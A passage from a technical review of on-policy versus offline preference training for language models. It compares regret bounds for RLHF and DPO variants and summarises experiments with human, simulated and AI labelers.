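If earlier rounds serve only to find a good sampler, developers might be able to construct one before training. Kim and colleagues do this with G-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses measurements to minimize the largest prediction variance. They adapt it to comparisons, then draw half of each round's data from the current policy and half from the design. Two rounds are enough, each with on the order of dR²/ε² labels, where d is the number of features. For d = 10, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 25,000 labels per round before constants, regardless of C. The error in this guarantee is weighted by the target policy, so it differs slightly from the distance used above.

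The half-and-half mixture is the same as in Ross and Bagnell's method for learning a model for planning, with the design as the exploration distribution. Developers could have chosen all of the first round's responses and half of the second's before training, so three quarters of the data are offline. The remaining quarter comes from a policy that has already learned something. Well-chosen offline responses can replace most of the on-policy sampling in the basic algorithm. But the construction requires knowing the features and solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for language.

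### Kim and colleagues' experiments

The first experiment trained a small Pythia model to summarise posts. In each of five rounds, the model wrote two summaries per prompt, a larger reward model picked the better one, and the team ran DPO on the results. The offline baseline trained for five passes over the first round's data. On-policy DPO kept improving, while offline DPO levelled off early and then got worse. However, on-policy DPO used new comparisons in every round, about five times as many distinct ones in total, so the experiment did not separate the effect of better coverage from that of more data.

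The second experiment used Llama 3 8B on general chat, again with a reward model as the labeler. The table shows win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

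On-policy preference distillation, which learns from the reward model's predicted probabilities, reached 44.0%, versus 36.5% offline. On TruthfulQA, however, offline DPO scored higher than on-policy DPO (57.2 versus 55.5). The steady improvement over rounds matches the theory's prediction, but a fixed scorer produced all the labels, so these results are not evidence for collecting fresh human labels.

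### Regret bounds

Other theories add up losses over all of training. Regret here means a shortfall in the quality of what the learner learned, not DAgger's excess loss.

Cen and colleagues bounded the regret of VPO, a method that explores deliberately. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied greedy sampling, which uses the optimal policy for the current reward model without an added incentive to explore. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) kept greedy sampling but changed the definition of regret.

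| Analysis | Regret in one round | Total over T rounds | Error after n offline comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Regularised value of π* minus that of the current policy | √T | 1/√n |
| Wu and colleagues | Regularised value of π* minus that of the current policy | log T | 1/n |
| Kang | True reward of the best response minus that of the reward model's top-ranked response | Bounded | e^{−cn} |

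In every row, the online total is the sum of the offline errors as the data grow. The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T, the sum of 1/t is about log T, and the sum of e^{−ct} is finite. The rates therefore do not favour on-policy collection, and any advantage must come from factors the table leaves out.

### Deliberate exploration

VPO fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, but subtracts from the loss α times the value that the best policy would have if the reward model were right. If two reward models fit the labels about equally well, VPO therefore chooses the more optimistic one. The offline version adds this term instead, which makes the reward model pessimistic. The offline version's error also depends on how well the data cover the target policy.

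In the earlier example with three responses, ordinary fitting gives C a score of −3 after it loses its only two comparisons. Suppose it lost one to A and one to B. With α = 4, the bonus outweighs both losses, so C gets the highest allowed score, 3, and the policy produces C almost every time.

Optimism has rescued the best response here, but it would have done the same for a terrible one. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, so only about one pair in 500,000 would now compare C with anything else, and raters would seldom get the chance to correct an inflated score. The regret bound contains a factor that allows for such cases:

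$$\text{Regret}_T \;\lesssim\; \exp(2B + B/\beta)\,\sqrt{\kappa\, d\, T}$$

Here B limits the size of the reward's weights, d is the number of features, and κ depends on a fixed distribution that VPO uses to set the zero point of the rewards. For B = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000. With d = 10 and κ = 1, the bound on average regret would fall below 0.1 only after about 26 trillion rounds, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

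Xie and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on 1/β with XPO, which adds a similar bonus to Online DPO but samples one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. An overrated C would then be compared with A or B in almost every pair. The guarantee holds even if the reference policy covers the target poorly, as long as the space of responses is not too hard to explore. Online DPO and offline DPO both fail in their hard example, so the decisive step is deliberate exploration rather than on-policy sampling.

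### Why greedy sampling can work

Wu and colleagues' method has no bonus. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, then refits on all the comparisons so far, as DAgger does. Its regret grows only as log T because, under a KL penalty, small errors in the reward reduce the regularised value very little. In the sky example, with β = 0.5, a reward model that scores A at 0.9 instead of 1 loses 0.0024 in regularised value, and one that scores A at 0.8 loses 0.0097, about four times as much. The loss is roughly proportional to the squared error, which falls as 1/t after t comparisons. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response. A small error can then change which response scores highest, and the loss may shrink only as fast as the error itself, 1/√t.

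Greedy sampling relies on coverage, so it would not help if the policy stopped producing some responses altogether. The KL penalty prevents that. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward model gives each response between e^{−1/β} and e^{1/β} times its probability under the reference policy.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) turn this into a short proof in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*. The proof is simplest when raters give numerical rewards, and a version for comparisons gives the same rate.

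1. The value lost in round t is at most S_t/β, where S_t is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from a policy in between the current one and the optimal one.
2. No such policy gives a response more than e^{2/β} times as often as any earlier policy did. S_t is therefore at most e^{2/β} times the error on the responses of any earlier round.
3. With high probability, the errors on all earlier rounds add up to at most L = 72 log(2NT³/δ), where N is the number of candidate reward models. Averaging over the t − 1 earlier rounds gives S_t ≤ e^{2/β}L/(t − 1).
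4. Summing over t gives a total regret of order (1/β)e^{2/β}L log T.

The second step would work equally well if every earlier response had come from the reference policy, and the ratio would be smaller, at most e^{1/β}. The same argument then bounds the error after n offline comparisons by a multiple of 1/n, and Wu and colleagues prove an offline theorem with this rate. Greedy sampling is efficient in theory because the KL penalty keeps all the policies close together, which helps learning from offline data as much as from on-policy data.

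The drawback of this bound is its exponential factor, e^{2/β}, which is 7.4 at β = 1 but 485 million at β = 0.1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.05. Kim and colleagues put the usual settings of β between 0.01 and 0.1, where the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. The failure of Online DPO also lasts for a number of rounds that is exponential in 1/β, so the exponential is not just a weakness of the proof.

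The simulations so far are small. Wu and colleagues compared greedy and optimistic sampling with six responses and β = 1, and greedy sampling had only slightly more regret. Wang, Hong and Wang used three prompts, three responses and numerical rewards, and varied β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, but optimistic sampling did better when the penalty was very weak. The greedy policy then concentrated on a few responses and could get stuck on poor ones.

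The √T and log T rates can both apply to the same problem, over different ranges of T. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves lower bounds for a learner that chooses among K responses and observes numerical rewards. While T is below K/β², no algorithm can guarantee regret much smaller than √(KT). Beyond that threshold, the unavoidable regret grows only logarithmically in T. For K = 100 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 10,000 rounds. With a weak penalty (small β) or many possible responses, training may end long before the logarithmic rate applies.

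### Ranking the best response first

Kang's measure, temperature-zero regret, depends only on which response the reward model ranks first, not on the policy's probabilities. In the sky example, it is zero whenever the reward model scores A above B. Scoring A at 0.9 instead of 1 therefore adds no regret by this measure, although it lowers the regularised value by 0.0024. Neither measure counts the policy's 35.1% rate of false answers as regret, because that policy is optimal under the KL penalty. Temperature-zero regret is most relevant when developers use the reward model to choose among several responses after training.

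Kang's bound on total regret assumes a margin by which the best response beats all others, for every reward function in the class. A nearly correct reward model then ranks the best response first and incurs no regret. The probability of a larger error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the total expected regret is finite. The margin assumption is demanding for text, because a slight rewording of the best response is often about as good.

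In Kang's simulation, with six responses and a margin of at least 0.27, regret per round was close to zero well before round 100. Offline comparisons from the reference policy also worked well. Over the first 1,000 of them, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than a curve proportional to 1/n.

Kang's guarantee is stronger for offline data. The proof measures the reward model's error on the reference policy's responses, which are the responses in the offline comparisons. On-policy comparisons require a correction for the change of distribution. For pairs of responses with rewards between −B and B, this correction reduces the constant c in e^{−cn} by a factor of e^{8B/β}, which is about 3,000 for B = 1 and β = 1, and about 5 × 10³⁴ for B = 1 and β = 0.1. On-policy collection is therefore not the reason for the fast rate. This does not show that on-policy labels are worse,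 because the guarantees are only upper bounds on regret.

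## Experiments that collect new labels in each round

The theorems conflict on whether on-policy collection is worthwhile, and experiments could resolve this by varying only the source of the labels. Suppose developers fit three reward models to 10,000 comparisons each, the first using responses from the reference policy, the second from the latest policy, and the third evenly from every policy so far. If only the number of labels matters, the three reward models will work equally well. If labels are more useful when they cover responses like those the policy now gives, the second model will work best. DAgger's argument for pooling supports the even spread, because a reward model fitted only to the latest round can lose accuracy on responses from earlier rounds.

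The main experiments with human raters don't include a reward model trained only on comparisons from the latest policy. They can therefore show that on-policy labels help, but not whether the benefit comes from pooling comparisons across rounds or from the new comparisons being more relevant to the current policy.

### Human raters

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were style tasks, which involved continuing a passage from a book in a positive tone or with vivid description. The other two were summarising Reddit posts and news articles. In each comparison, raters chose the best of four responses.

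In the online runs, raters judged the current policy's responses while PPO was running. The team fitted the reward model once before PPO began and 19 more times during training, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far. This is DAgger's aggregation step applied to a reward model. To track progress, the team also asked raters to compare two responses from the original model with two from the current policy, and added those labels to the pool. This mixed in some data from a fixed source, which protects against poor coverage. In the offline runs, raters judged only the original model's responses.

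| Task | Labels per run | Raters preferred online | Raters preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts, but its detailed results give 64%. The online and offline runs used equal numbers of labels, so the lead on summaries does not come from more data. On the style tasks, offline runs with 5,000 labels did about as well as offline runs with 20,000, so better labels had little room to improve the results.

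The lead on summaries is somewhat uncertain. Each percentage is based on 1,024 articles or posts, so the sampling error is small, but training runs also differ by chance, and paying raters for repeated runs was too expensive. On the Reddit posts, the online run with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against the online run with 30,000. On the news articles, online training also scored about three points higher on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap may be largely noise.

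Online collection also made it harder to check the raters' work. The summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred their summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Labels went into the reward model as they arrived, so the team often discovered poor labelling only after a run had finished. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains.

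*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of schedule with a 52-billion-parameter model. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and chose the better of two responses at each turn. The team ran iterated RLHF on all the labels collected so far, updating the policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

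The helpfulness data came from three sources: 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, 52,000 from a system that usually generated 16 responses and kept the one with the highest reward-model score, and 22,000 from the successive RLHF policies. The final reward model correctly predicted 74%, 70% and 67% of held-out labels from these sources, respectively. Its accuracy was lower on newer data because better policies gave responses that were harder to rank.

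Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policy to an earlier one trained without online data. But the online policy had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled test. One policy used a reward model trained on the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model. The other used a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 from each source. All other training settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

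This rules out the number of labels as the explanation, but the runs also differed in their reinforcement learning prompts, which came from the comparison data. The pool of crowdworkers also changed over the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, which would favour the later labels. Only a third of the mixture came from RLHF policies. Another third came from selecting among the starting model's own responses, so some of the gain may reflect better responses in the comparisons rather than a match with the current policy.

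*Llama 2* (2023) describes the same loop on a much larger scale. Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in 14 batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of its chat model. It kept collecting new batches because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's responses change. Raters compared responses from two different versions of the model, so the data were only partly on-policy. Meta trained the reward models on all the batches and on public datasets, and saw no harm from the public data.

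The chat model improved from version to version, and the last version won more than 60% of comparisons with ChatGPT, with GPT-4 as the judge. But Meta did not train an offline version with the same number of labels. The amount of data grew with each version, and the training algorithm changed after the fourth. Reward-model accuracy was still rising with more data at the end of the project, so the additional labels could explain much of the improvement.

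A problem with the third version gives some direct support for pooling. Up to that point, Meta had fine-tuned each version only on the best-scoring responses from the one before. The third version was better overall but worse at writing rhyming poems. *Llama 2* reports that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this, but gives no figures. DAgger keeps old data to prevent this kind of forgetting. But Meta pooled the responses that the policy learned to copy, not preference labels, and judged the result informally.

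Later comparisons of this kind with human raters appear rare. *RLTHF* (2025) adds human labels over several rounds, but to responses from existing datasets, so the policy never affects what people judge. Reward-model accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with people labelling only 6% of one dataset. The main obstacle to online collection is cost. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), a study of automated replies to customer reviews, cites cost as the reason for using stored data. Researchers have mostly turned to simulated raters, which also let them repeat runs and control the labelling standard.

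### Pooling with a simulated rater

The experiments by Wolf and colleagues come closest to separating the three explanations. They used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing preference training, and replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters and the trained reward models had 70 million. Each of the four rounds added labels on 1,000 prompts and ended with 6,000 steps of PPO.

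The team compared three ways of using the labels, restarting the policy from the supervised model each time. The table shows the results after four rounds, with the first round for comparison.

| Reward model's training data | Comparisons | Gold score as the policy moved away from its start |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, from the starting model | 1,000 | Fell below zero past a KL divergence of about 200 |
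| Round 4 only | 1,000 | Stayed positive |
| Equal samples from all four rounds | 1,000 | Stayed positive, slightly higher |
| Everything from all four rounds | 4,000 | Highest, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 |

Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far did best, and was already ahead in the second round. But by the end, this method had used four times as many comparisons as the others. Wolf and colleagues link its lead to the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that more training data reduces over-optimisation.

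A fairer test of pooling compares the two fourth-round reward models trained on 1,000 comparisons each. The model trained on a sample from all four rounds did only slightly better than the one trained on the last round alone. This fits DAgger's argument for keeping old data, but such a small difference is weak evidence because the team ran the last-round version with four random seeds and the others with eight.

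The relevance of the comparisons mattered more than their number. The reward models in the first two rows of the table trained on equal numbers of comparisons, and both policies started from the same supervised model, but only the reward model trained on a later policy's responses prevented the collapse. This result supports one part of the argument for DAgger, that labels should cover the learner's own behaviour. It is also consistent with the theorem by Kim and colleagues, whose algorithm discards old data and still improves between rounds.

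The experiment doesn't include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting model, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement over the first round would have come from collecting more labels at the start.

Another way to use old labels is to keep the reward model from each round and average the models' scores. With the small reward models, this did no better than using only the latest model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, by the fourth round averaging did nearly as well as training on all the data. So the earlier labels were useful, but a developer may not need to pool them in one dataset.

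Gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The estimate by Gao and colleagues also implies diminishing returns, with the second round adding 0.69·b·d to the gold score, the third 0.41·b·d and the fourth 0.29·b·d. The match is only qualitative, because their calculation assumes one policy continues through all the stages, whereas the best method here restarted the policy.

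#### Restarting the policy

Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When the team continued from the previous policy, over-optimisation in the early rounds carried over into later ones. The average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, although the same way of sampling labels gave steady improvement when the policy restarted. Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous policy's weights and the weights that policy had started from gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

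Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become less varied. Low variety hinders further optimisation and makes new labels less informative. Refitting the reward model alone cannot repair such a policy. Restarting throws away useful progress as well as mistakes, which limits how far the policy can improve.

They also examine whether the loop should settle, using a theory called performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they are later tested on. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy against it, labelling that policy's responses and refitting would produce the same reward model. Repeatedly refitting on the latest data converges quickly to a stable reward model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and if small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the responses.

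The last condition generally fails. In these experiments β was 0.0001, so increasing the difference between two scores by 0.001 would multiply the ratio of the two responses' optimal probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. PPO stops well short of the optimum, which reduces this effect, but the theorem no longer guarantees convergence.

### Fresh labels from a language model

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, 2024) tested online AI feedback, in which a language model labels the policy's new responses at every training step. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the labeler was a large version, PaLM 2-L. Each DPO update used 128 new pairs. They also tried IPO and SLiC, which, like DPO, fit the policy directly to comparisons but use different loss functions. The offline policies trained on existing human preference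 data. Human raters compared the resulting policies.

| Task | Method | Online won | Tie | Offline won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

Online training tended to produce longer responses, which raters often prefer. But when the team compared responses of similar length on the Reddit task, raters still gave online DPO higher scores than offline DPO.

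These margins are much larger than those in the human-label experiments, but the online and offline policies differed in more than the source of their responses. People labeled the offline data, while PaLM 2-L labeled the online data. The online policies also received new pairs at every step. Offline DPO began to overfit after about 3,500 steps, and online DPO overtook it after 4,000 steps, having used 512,000 new pairs. More labels, a different labeler and more relevant responses could all have contributed to the margins.

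Guo and colleagues varied the labeler on the Reddit task and used Gemini Pro as the judge. Online DPO beat offline DPO 82.1% of the time when PaLM 2-L provided the labels, 46.7% with a smaller labeler, and 35.8% with one the same size as the policy. With the two smaller labelers, the online policy did worse than the one trained on stored human labels, even though it received fresh labels on its own responses. On-policy collection did not make up for a weak labeler, just as it does not make up for a poor expert in DAgger.

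Another test better isolates the value of fresh labels. The team trained a second online DPO policy with a fixed reward model as its labeler, the one it had used for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The AI feedback came from PaLM 2-L in both cases. The policy with the fixed reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against the one that received fresh labels, again judged by Gemini Pro. Both policies sampled on-policy, so sampling alone cannot explain the difference. However, a reward model only approximates its labeler even on familiar responses, so the test does not show how much of the gap came from the change in responses during training. In *CroCo*, an adaptation of this method with a fixed reward model stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score, while offline DPO gained about 0.6.

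These results do not show that pooling helps, because online DPO uses each pair once and then discards it. Online DPO is still related to no-regret learning, since gradient descent does not require storing old data, and earlier batches continue to influence the policy through its weights. The results are equally compatible with a no-regret account and with the simpler claim that labels help more when they are plentiful, accurate and relevant.

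Later work has given the policy more information per response. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a language model scored responses numerically instead of choosing between them, and the resulting policies beat those trained by Guo and colleagues' method. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a strong model in place of a human expert to write comments that help a weaker model grade the policy's responses. These comments are closer to what DAgger's expert provides, since they can describe what a better response would contain.

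### Equal numbers of labels from one rater

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods using the same simulated rater and the same number of labels throughout, which removes two of the confounds in Guo and colleagues' comparison. The team trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback.

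| Method | Source of responses | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Train one reward model, then one policy |
| Periodic | The latest policy, updated every 25,600 comparisons | Restart the reward model and policy, and train on all comparisons so far |
| Online | The latest policy, updated every 64 comparisons | Make small changes to the reward model and policy |
| Information-directed exploration | The latest policy, with the most informative pair chosen from 16 responses | As in the online method |

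The periodic method is the closest to DAgger. It keeps every comparison, refits the reward model, and runs for about eight rounds with 200,000 labels. It also restarts the policy, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues. With the same number of comparisons, all three methods that sampled from the latest policy did much better than offline training. This is strong evidence that online methods don't do better simply because they receive more labels.

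The experiment still does not isolate the effect of pooling, because no method refits the reward model on the latest batch alone. The online and exploration methods also beat offline training, and they make small updates on each new batch instead of refitting on all the data so far. A large gain therefore does not require pooling, although the periodic method may benefit from it.

The setting also favours the theory because the simulated rater draws its choices from the Bradley–Terry model, applies the same standard throughout training, and judges the final policies. The experiment therefore does not show whether the gains would persist with inconsistent human raters or a changing standard. Each method was also tuned separately by trial and error, which could explain some of the differences.

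In online training, Asghari and colleagues update the policy to make a response more likely if the reward model expects it to beat the other response, and less likely otherwise. With this update alone, performance improved for a while and then fell sharply, even though the reward model kept receiving labels on current responses. They prevented the fall by adding a small positive constant to the update signal, which slightly favours every sampled response. The regret bound for the reward model does not cover this kind of failure in policy training.

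The largest gain came from choosing which responses to compare. The exploration method estimates uncertainty with 100 small networks attached to the reward model. It generates 16 responses to each prompt and selects the pair on which the networks' predicted preferences vary most. With the starting model, for a question about a passage's sentiment, the method would pass over a pair such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and choose one such as "positive" and "Neutral." When a policy keeps producing nearly identical responses, this wastes fewer comparisons on them.

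Exploration with fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched offline training with 200,000. This tenfold saving overstates the effect of fresh on-policy labels alone, because it also reflects frequent updates and the choice of pairs. The paper projects a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons, but it gets that figure by extending fitted curves well beyond the data. Careful selection of pairs does not always help. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of online DPO with a fixed labelling budget, more elaborate ways of choosing pairs struggled to outperform random choice.

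## Experiments that sample on-policy but use a fixed scorer

On-policy training can help a great deal even when no person judges the new responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, using a fixed reward model to rank responses to chat prompts and a program to check answers to maths problems. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses. In the other runs, the team regularly updated the response-writing model to the latest policy.

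| Replacement of the model that writes responses | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (chat) | Arena-Hard score (chat) | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.3% | 32.0 | 47.4% |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.2% | 39.4 | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | – | – | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1 | 57.2% |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7% | 58.5 | – |
| Every step | 83.1% | 62.8 | 58.7% |

GPT-4 judged the chat responses. With GPT-4o as the judge, the AlpacaEval gap was smaller but still large, at 60.1% against 38.3%. Each task used the same scorer in every run, so the gain came from refreshing the responses. Replacing the model every 10 or 100 steps worked about as well as replacing it at every step, so the responses did not have to be perfectly current.

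In DAgger, such gains come from the expert's corrections in new situations. The maths runs fit that explanation fairly well, because their scorer, a program that compares final answers with known solutions, is about as reliable on new responses as on old ones. The chat runs fit it badly, because their reward model only approximates what people want and is not corrected when the policy's responses change.

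To see what a guarantee could still cover, write r̂ for the fixed scorer's reward and Δ = r* − r̂ for its error. The earlier decomposition of lost value gives

$$V_{r^*}(\pi^*) - V_{r^*}(\pi) \;\le\; \Big[\max_{\pi'} V_{\hat r}(\pi') - V_{\hat r}(\pi)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta]$$

The bracketed term is the policy's shortfall as measured by the scorer, and further training can shrink it to zero. The other two terms come from the scorer's errors, and on-policy sampling leaves Δ unchanged. A no-regret guarantee for this kind of training therefore concerns agreement with the scorer, not with people. This does not yet explain why on-policy sampling brings a policy closer to what people want than offline training on the same human comparisons does.

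### The same loss, online and offline

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested several explanations for the gap on models that are small by current standards. Their four datasets covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness, and side-by-side chatbot comparisons by users of the Chat Arena site. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every dataset in place of human raters.

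The offline policies trained directly on the pairs relabelled by the simulated rater. For the online runs, the team first fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same pairs, then used it as a fixed scorer to label the policy's new responses. This scorer only approximated the simulated rater.

All the policies in the main comparison had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss, which for each pair is, up to a constant factor,

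$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

For a single pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two logarithms widens. IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β), which is 5 for β = 0.1.

Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model and used the simulated rater to judge them. As divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for both online and offline training, the usual sign of over-optimisation. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, most clearly for summaries and helpfulness. More tuning does not explain the online lead, because the team tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs.

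### The shuffling test

Perhaps online training does better because its data cover more responses, including those of many successive policies. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000 in total (32 per step for 4,000 steps). Training a fresh copy of the starting model on these pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. The team then trained on the same pairs in shuffled order.

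The shuffled data recovered little of the online gain on three datasets but came much closer to the online result on Chat Arena. Light shuffling did not hurt performance overall, but heavier shuffling did. This fits the finding by Lanchantin and colleagues that slightly old responses work well.

These results are evidence against both data coverage as a full explanation and a simple aggregation account. Follow-the-Leader refits on the whole pool, so its final choice does not depend on the order in which the data arrived. If having the right pool were enough, shuffling the data should have had little effect.

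However, Follow-the-Leader finds the best fit to the pool, whereas these policies took a limited number of gradient steps. In the original order, the first pairs are ones the starting model could easily have generated, and each later pair comes from a policy close to the one in training. After shuffling, training includes pairs from much later policies from the start, and the starting model may learn little from them in the steps available.

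IPO also has a different target when the data are pooled. If μ is the distribution that the responses came from and it covers every possible response, the ideal policy for IPO is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\mu\mid x)/\beta\big)$$

where P(y ≻ μ | x) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from μ. Suppose raters prefer an excellent response to a good one 80% of the time, the good one to a bad one 95% of the time, and the excellent one to the bad one 98.7% of the time. If nearly all responses in the data are bad, the excellent and good responses win almost equally often. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy then raises the odds of excellent over good by a factor of only 1.4. If nearly all responses in the data are good, the factor is 20, and if half are good and half bad, it is 5.4. In online training, μ is the current policy, so the target becomes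 more demanding as the policy improves. Shuffled data keep the weak early responses in the mixture throughout. DPO's target does not depend on μ in this way if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data cover every response.

Two further results suggest that the effect of order depends on how the policy learns. When the team trained the policy to imitate the winning response in each pair instead of using IPO, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. As the policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and shuffled data narrowed on two of three datasets, while the gap between online training and the original offline data narrowed more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of the online gain for large models than for small ones.

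The test also leaves out the kind of pooling most like DAgger, in which developers add fresh labels and refit the reward model, as Wolf and colleagues did. Because Tang and colleagues never refitted their scorer, their result is evidence about how a policy learns from a fixed set of pairs, not about whether a reward model benefits from old labels.

### Learning from a better policy's responses

According to the theory of Kim and colleagues, comparisons are most informative when the responses come from a policy near the target. Tang and colleagues tried a setup close to this. They generated both responses in every pair with the final online policy, labelled the pairs with the simulated rater, and trained a new policy on them from the original starting model. The new policy was only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the policy that generated its data.

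Pairing responses from step 800 of the online run with responses from step 4,000 did not help much either, although the paired responses differed more in quality. Results were better when one response came from the starting model and the other from step 800. For offline training, including at least one response that the starting model might have written seemed to matter more than quality or contrast.

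A likely reason is that the loss depends only on relative changes in probability. Suppose the starting model gives each of two responses a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Training can reach IPO's target gap of 5 by making the better one e⁵ ≈ 148 times more likely, yet the policy would still almost never generate it. Kim and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that training finds the best fit in each round and that responses share a fixed list of features, so that what the model learns from one pair carries over to others. A neural network trained for a few thousand steps may satisfy neither assumption.

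### Classifying and generating

A policy trained with IPO or DPO implies a reward, so researchers can use it to predict which of two responses wins. On the relabelled pairs, Tang and colleagues found that offline policies predicted 60% to 70% of the labels correctly, while online policies stayed around or slightly below 50%. The online policies still wrote better responses, and even among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to response quality.

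More surprisingly, no policy, not even the online ones, ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance. If the policy is the learner, DAgger's regret bound concerns this ability. Tang and colleagues suggest that as soon as the policy learns to separate the current pairs, its responses change and it faces new pairs. Accuracy differs from regret, but the online policies evidently improved without becoming good at predicting labels on their own responses.

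Offline training can raise accuracy without making good responses more likely. The winning responses in the dataset became less probable in every run, and their probability fell most in offline training. An offline policy can lower the loss by reducing the probability of losing responses even more than that of winning ones, which shifts probability to responses outside the dataset, as Song and colleagues describe. On-policy sampling limits this shift by including the newly likely responses in the comparisons.

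The scorer was more accurate than any of the policies, but its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data. Tang and colleagues think this partly explains the eventual decline in win rate.

### Is scoring easier to learn than generating?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that the online advantage should not exist in theory, because a reward model's labels on new responses contain no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons that trained it. The paper proves that fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, provided that the reward models and policies can express the same reward functions and each stage of training finds its exact optimum. The version of this result that covers DPO also assumes that the policy class contains the ideal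 solution.

In practice, they still found a gap between online and offline DPO. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model had the same starting point and network as the offline policy, apart from one added layer that produced the score, and it was trained on the same human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post before the run began. The reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a pair. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the lead was about the same when they used only a fraction of the human comparisons.

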